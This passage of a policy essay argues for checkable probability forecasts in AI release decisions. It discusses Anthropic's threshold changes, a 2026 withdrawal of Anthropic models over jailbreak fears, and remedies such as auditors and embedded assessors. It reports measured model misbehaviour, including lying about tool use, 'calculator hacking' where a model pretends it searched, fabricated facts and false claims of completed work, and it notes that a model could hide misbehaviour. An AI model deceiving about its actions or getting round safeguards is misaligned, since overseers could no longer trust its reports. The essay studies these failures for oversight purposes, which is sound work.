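Despite the verdict, Anthropic added filters that restrict advanced biology in Fable 5, the general-use version of the model, and planned to give only vetted users access to the full abilities. These measures are close to what its policy prescribes for models that cross the threshold. Thezvi expects leading developers in general to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when it is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He also expects them to change the threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would still prefer companies to follow the original wording, since people in a hurry to release a model can easily find reasons why a rule should not apply.

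Outsiders can't easily check the verdicts under the new wording. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, and points out how much the assessment depends on tests that need human participants. Such tests would be slow and expensive for outsiders to repeat.

In July, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research. The threshold now remains uncrossed if overall progress stays constant or slows down, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress does not suggest this has begun. That aim is coherent, but it means the threshold can remain uncrossed when AI is already doing much of the work.

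A legal duty would give developers more reason to redefine events, because a lower probability would then have legal value. Some early definitions will turn out to be bad, so developers should be able to change them, but they could publish estimates under both definitions for a year. If a developer gave its next model a 70% chance of crossing the old threshold and a 20% chance of crossing the new one, readers would know that the rewording accounted for the 50-point difference. Anthropic already publishes a log of its changes, which is how critics noticed this one. SaferAI found frameworks that had become weaker without any such explanation.

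### Numbers that claim too much

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against official probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or the forecaster's own track record can justify trusting a forecast. Human extinction by AI has no precedents, and there is no theory for calculating its probability. Forecasters can't build up a track record for it either, because those who are good at predicting elections may be bad at estimating tiny chances of unprecedented events.

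They point to a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%, a gap that months of discussion did little to close. They think a government that restricts people's freedom based on one of these figures is acting on a guess. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

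The objection is largely persuasive for forecasts of extinction, and it would be unwise to make a company's permission to release a model depend on a single published figure. But the objection is much weaker for the narrower forecasts inside a release decision, such as how soon outsiders will get around a filter, because developers can build a track record on those.

Sometimes no single policy suits every estimate of a risk. Governments can improve disease surveillance whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, but a developer either releases a model or doesn't. If the added risk would be tolerable at the lower figure but not at the higher one, and nobody gives a number, the decision depends on someone's unstated guess.

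Anthropic's August report gives an example of what a cautious number might look like. According to thezvi, for new kinds of weapons, Anthropic put the chance that each threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. The low ends multiply to one in 200,000 for each actor, and the high ends to one in 500. With ten such actors, the range would be one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches the two overall figures thezvi quotes. Anthropic considered one in 50, or about 0.2% a year, to be towards the high end.

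A range with a 400-fold spread is too wide to be falsely precise. It also led to a better argument than the word "low" had, because Thezvi could dispute particular inputs. He asks how many actors Anthropic is counting. He thinks large states would try far more often if they expected to succeed, that accidental release makes the 5–20% too low, and that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps. He would not put the risk as low as 0.2% a year even without AI. Anthropic had no legal duty to publish the figures, which suggests that the difficulty of estimating is not always what stops developers from publishing estimates.

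### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days of their release. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stricter safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. A universal jailbreak would therefore have given the public the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted organisations.

According to Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, the dispute began when Amazon's chief executive told officials that the models might be vulnerable to jailbreaks. By the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department had applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which involved asking the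 model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. The models became available again on 1 July.

Neither side published an estimate of how likely a universal jailbreak was, or of how much harm the narrow one could do. Anthropic had reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and had conceded that preventing them completely was probably impossible. By the rule of three from the section on tolerable risk, 1,000 hours without a success rules out only success rates above about three per 1,000 hours. If the public spent 10,000 equally skilled hours trying, up to about 30 successes would be consistent with the test. Most users are less skilled than the institute's staff, but there are many more of them.

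The two sides may have disagreed mainly about what a narrow jailbreak implies. Suppose both gave a 10% chance that Fable 5 had a universal weakness, and a 90% chance that, if it did, someone would find a narrow jailbreak in the first week. The table shows how much the chance of a universal weakness, once someone finds a narrow jailbreak, depends on how often people find narrow jailbreaks in models without a universal weakness.

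| Chance of a narrow jailbreak in a week if there is no universal weakness | Chance of a universal weakness after someone finds a narrow one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) ≈ 14% |
| 10% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50% |

The discovery would seem routine to someone who believes the first row and alarming to someone who believes the second. Before the release, Anthropic could have published a forecast such as "We think there is a 60% chance that somebody will find a narrow jailbreak in the first week." It would then have predicted the discovery, and officials would have had a specific claim to dispute.

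Publishing a probability might not have helped. Uren would like formal assessments of new models before governments make such decisions, but he doubts that data would have moved this administration. Officials had asked Anthropic to delay the release, and it had declined. He thinks the company's poor relationship with the White House mattered more than the evidence. Officials might also have treated an honest forecast of 60% as a reason to block the release. If so, the next developer would have published a lower number or none.

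### Remedies for bad incentives

Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for an honest estimate, or give the job of estimating to somebody with less reason to shade it.

| Remedy | Problem it eases | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Fear that an estimate will become evidence in court | Victims may lose useful evidence |
| Confidential filing | Lawsuits, bad publicity, leaks of dangerous details | The public can't check the estimates |
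| Outside forecasters | The developer's interest in a low figure | They know less about the model |
| Embedded assessors | Outsiders' lack of information | They depend on the company for access |

A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. American road safety law has one that fits this problem well. Federal programmes require states to list their most dangerous roads, but states feared that injured drivers would use the lists against them. Congress therefore barred the lists as evidence in lawsuits over accidents, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2003. As a result, an injured driver can't use a state's own list to prove that the state knew about a dangerous junction.

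SB 53 includes a much narrower protection. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. That would protect a developer from a fine under this law if its honest estimate turned out badly, but not from a suit by victims. A wider safe harbour should cover the estimate but not the decision. A court could then still find a developer negligent for ignoring a cheap precaution, but lawyers couldn't use its written estimate of "1%" alone to show that it was callous.

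Confidential filing already exists in both places. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and exempts those summaries from public records requests. A company might give a regulator a more candid estimate than it would give the public. But it would still have a motive to persuade, because it wants the regulator's approval, and outsiders wouldn't know if its forecasts kept turning out wrong. The June dispute, in which officials relied on private calls and verbal evidence, also shows how hard it is to judge a decision when both sides keep their reasons private. Publishing the estimates after two years would restore some accountability.

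Outside forecasters have no product to sell, but who pays them can still affect what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different system. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers chose which factories each auditor visited, and other inspectors checked a sample of the readings. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

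This field experiment is some of the best evidence for any remedy because it involved real companies. The main difference is that nobody can remeasure a one-in-10,000 risk the way an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, so the arrangement should transfer best to forecasts that can be checked soon. Outsiders can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to money, like the forecasters who overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

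Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But it requires a full outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the published report omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report. A review can add information even when it agrees with the company. METR's review of the February report agreed with its verdict of "very low" but found that the company's evidence did not support that verdict.

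Embedded assessors work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. There is some evidence that access helps. According to thezvi, a METR staff member who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

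Assessors who spend months in a company's office may come to share its assumptions. To limit this, they could write down their own probabilities before they see the company's. If the company then put the chance of a serious filter failure at 2% and the assessors put it at 15%, publishing both numbers would force the company to explain the difference before it released the model. Both companies could also end the arrangement if they disliked the results, but a regulator could reduce this problem by making access a legal requirement.

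## How to write release forecasts that can be checked

Righetti put the current annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15%. By the rule of three (three divided by the rate), the world would have to go 2,000 years without such an epidemic before anyone could reject a rate that high at the 5% level. Righetti also estimated an annual chance of about 1% for a world with much more capable AI and no safeguards. Choosing between the two estimates would be faster, but it would still take about 350 years without such an epidemic to favour 0.15% over 1% by 20 to 1. Ten such years would shift the odds by only 9%.

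Nobody can score the headline figure in a release decision in time to learn from it, but many of the forecasts behind it are easier to score. With many trials, the rule of three lets people check forecasts of rare events quickly. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a sample of 100,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an event with a true rate of about 0.003%. A popular chatbot has far more conversations than that in a day.

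### The parts of a checkable forecast

To make a forecast checkable, a developer has to define the event in advance, set a deadline, give a probability or an interval, name the evidence that will settle the question, appoint a judge, and commit to a response if things turn out badly. Developers often leave out some of these details. OpenAI's 2025 warning about biology had no deadline, and Anthropic's forecast of how often jailbreaks would be available did not specify whose access it covered.

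Here are three complete forecasts for an imaginary model, with invented numbers.

| | Test score | Safeguard repair | Open rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Nobody gets the model above 60% on a named hacking test, whatever tools they use | The company takes more than 30 days to repair the first universal jailbreak that anyone reports | Somebody publishes the weights of a model that matches this one on the same test |
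| Deadline | Six months after release | Covers reports in the first six months | One year after release |
| Probability | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Evidence | Outside users' best results, which the judge reruns | Dated reports and a retest of the repair | The judge's tests of each major open model |
| Judge | The group that runs the test | An assessor embedded in the company | The group that runs the test |
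| Response if things go badly | Repeat the danger assessment with the users' tools | Restrict the affected subject to vetted users until the repair works | Warn defenders and recalculate the marginal risk |

Most of the effort in writing a forecast that can be checked goes into defining its terms. In the second forecast, the 30 days should start when the developer receives the report, not when it accepts that the problem is real. The developer also has to decide beforehand how to treat the forecast if nobody reports a jailbreak. In this example, the forecast would be void.

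The third forecast, a 10% chance that an open model will match this one within a year, should make readers suspicious because open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. The developer needs a good explanation for that number. Readers would be less likely to ask for one if the developer had written only "we do not expect an equivalent open model soon."

The response depends on the event, whether or not the forecast was wrong. A slow repair would leave users exposed, even though it wouldn't prove that the developer had misjudged the probability.

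### Why three forecasts prove little

Suppose the model stays below 60% and the repair takes more than 30 days, but no equivalent open model appears. The Brier score is

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.18.

This score beats the 0.25 the developer would have got by answering 50% every time, but luck could easily explain it. If engineers had finished the repair on day 29, the score would have been about 0.05. If the repair had been slow and users had also pushed the model above 60%, it would have been 0.38. Even if all three probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be about 0.15.

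A well-calibrated developer would need about 40 independent forecasts like these to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it does better than answering 50% every time. Ten forecasts for each of four models would be enough. But this is an easy test to pass, and detecting a developer that reports half the actual risk takes more forecasts.

| Developer's probability | True frequency | Forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error |
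|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 85 |
| 1% | 2% | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 10,000 |

These numbers assume independent outcomes, but outcomes for a single model are rarely independent. If users find a way to get much more out of the model, several forecasts may fail together. With a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of outcomes, 40 forecasts provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Forecasts spread over several models and years are therefore more informative than a long list for a single release.

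### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

OpenAI has made forecasts of this kind and published the errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate among these simulated replies was the forecast for real use.

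The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They fixed the categories, the scoring rule and the measurement period of 7 to 21 days after release. Their plans specify which statistical tests to run and include almost everything in the specimen forecasts except what OpenAI would do if, for example, some misbehaviour proved ten times as common as predicted.

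The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

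The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, meaning cases where a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. An older method, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got seven right. Three of its six failures were in one category, extremism, where it found no bad replies from any of the models and so couldn't predict a direction.

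But the simulation's average score was no better than that of the simplest forecast, which assumes each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but many rates had barely moved, and for those its own errors made the forecasts worse. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in eight. A developer could reasonably start from the old rate and depart from it only when the simulation predicts a large change.

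The table shows revised forecasts. After registering its original forecasts before release, OpenAI improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. Outsiders have to trust the team on that, since the conversations already existed. The original forecasts didn't beat the old rates either. The team later discovered that it had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made its method look better than it was, and published the correction. Because the versions are dated, readers can see how each change affected the result.

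### Scoring rare behaviour

Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. For a single event with a stated probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The choice of rule makes a big difference for rare events. If the true rate of calculator hacking is 35.2 cases per 100,000, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 has an expected Brier score only about 0.03% worse than a perfect forecast's, but an expected logarithmic score about 23% worse.

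The logarithmic penalty is infinite if someone forecasts a 0% chance of an event that then happens. To avoid this, the researchers added half a case to every count, so zero cases in 100,000 replies became a forecast of 0.0005%. But like the Brier score, the logarithmic rule gives almost the same penalty to forecasts of 1% and 0.01% when no catastrophe happens.

The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies. Release documents usually leave out forecasts about such surprises. Among some 700,000 sampled replies, a behaviour that common should appear about 20 times, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new misbehaviour, but this is reassuring only if the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence that it does. The researchers could cite one earlier case,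 in which the same kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

The conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use and excluded business customers and coding agents. Even within that setting, a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI warned in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

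### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. They estimated the probability that a prompt would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a single trial, but somebody can keep trying it until the model answers.

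They found that the risk from the worst prompt grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If *p* is the probability of a dangerous answer to the riskiest of *n* prompts, then −log *p* shrinks as a power of *n*. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts gets a dangerous answer one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one one time in 100 (10⁻²). Increasing the number of prompts tenfold halved the exponent, from −4 to −2. The method predicts that the exponent will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then get a dangerous answer one time in ten, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in three.

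Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of experiments, some of which started from only 100 prompts, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000.

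A forecast can be off by a factor of ten and still be useful for telling whether a failure will happen once a year or every hour, but not if it is off by a factor of thousands. However, the method was too optimistic only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten riskiest.

The comparison was also an easier test than forecasting a real release. The "deployment" was a larger batch of prompts that an AI model had written in the same way as the test prompts, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Most experiments measured the chance of one particular dangerous sentence, not of useful instructions in general. OpenAI's study is better evidence about real use. Anthropic's method is designed to predict rarer failures, but nobody has yet shown that it does so after a release.

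### Who should make the forecasts

A company's staff know its model best, but they have a stake in the forecast. Subject experts have less of a stake, but expertise in a field doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial of AI assistance. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

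Success on questions like these may be weak evidence of who is right on the larger ones. Among the 15, the middle half of the estimates for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range. A regulator that chose its advisers by their past accuracy would still have to decide between such different estimates.

AI systems are now serious candidates for making these forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The choice of programs still matters, because a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. People also took the top four individual places.

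The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparisons based on short-term questions can support only limited conclusions. Good Judgment provides superforecasters to paying clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair because many release forecasts cover a year or more.

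AI forecasters can cheaply answer hundreds of questions, including the same question worded in opposite ways. But a developer shouldn't rely on a model to forecast its own misbehaviour, since a model that hides its misbehaviour could also give a misleading forecast.

Outsiders can forecast some behaviour without a company's private data. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which may make deception harder to spot.

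It would be sensible to collect separate probabilities from staff, outside forecasters and AI systems before any of them see the others' answers, and to publish them all. After 50 or 100 questions, the group with the best record on a type of question should have its forecasts given more weight on that type. Staff who prove overconfident can get feedback or training, though a short training text had only a modest effect on the officials who read it.

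Someone independent should judge the outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have set in advance. An audit should also cover how outcomes are measured. OpenAI used the same automated graders for its forecasts and for the outcomes. If a grader misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate of lying is twice the forecast.

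### Forecasts for decisions not taken

A developer choosing between two options needs a forecast for each. Suppose it forecasts a 20% chance of a serious safeguard failure within 90 days if it releases a model now, and 5% if it waits for a better filter. It waits, and nothing goes wrong. The 5% forecast scores well, but the 20% forecast, which was the reason for waiting, can never be scored because the developer didn't take that option.

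Simply comparing the outcomes of past decisions can give a misleading picture of how delay affects failures. If a company releases at once only when a model looks safe, its records might show failures after 4% of immediate releases and 10% of delayed ones. The rate is higher for delayed releases because the company delayed its riskiest models, but it could be misread as evidence that waiting causes failures.

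When the stakes are low, a company can get fairer evidence by assigning options at random. It might give two versions of a filter to similar groups of customers and forecast the failure rate of each, so that it can check both forecasts against outcomes. No responsible company would decide at random whether to release a model that might help start an epidemic, so for the most serious decisions the forecast for the rejected option will remain unscored.

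Conditional forecasts are still useful when the condition is evidence instead of a decision. The median forecast from Parry and colleagues' panel was an outbreak risk of 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the laboratory trial, and 1.3% if half of them did. A developer that publishes such figures before a test commits itself to how the result will change its risk estimate. If half the novices then succeed and the company still says the risk is about 0.3%, it has to explain why it abandoned its earlier forecast.

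### When easy questions crowd out important ones

A developer that wants a good average score can forecast things it already knows. Suppose it gives 99% to 45 trivial events, all of which happen, and 10% to five serious safeguard failures, which all happen too. Its Brier score is

(45 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.81) / 50 ≈ 0.08.

That looks excellent next to 0.25, although the developer was badly wrong every time it mattered.

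Comparing each forecast with a simple alternative removes most of the reward for padding. Anyone could have given 99% to the trivial events, so including them gives the developer no advantage over the alternative. If the alternative gives 99% to those events and 50% to the five failures, it scores about 0.025, and the developer's score is more than three times worse. OpenAI's comparison with the previous model's rates served the same purpose, and it made the simulation look less impressive than its accuracy alone would have.

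Even an honest developer will tend to forecast the harms it can count. OpenAI's 20 categories include harassment, invented facts and false claims about completed work. These are worth reducing, but success in forecasting them is weak evidence that the company can forecast the threats behind its hardest release decisions, such as a model starting an epidemic.

Forecast questions should test the assumptions behind the argument for release. Suppose the ceiling on added risk is 2%, and the developer estimates that a release adds 1.5% if repairs take a week and 4% if they take two months. A forecast of repair times could stop the release, but a forecast of a test score that would only move the risk from 1.5% to 1.6% could not. Outside assessors could choose some of the questions, since a developer may not want to ask ones that could stop its release. Some assumptions, such as how many people want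 to cause an epidemic, can't be checked. The developer should still publish its estimates for these and mark them as impossible to score.
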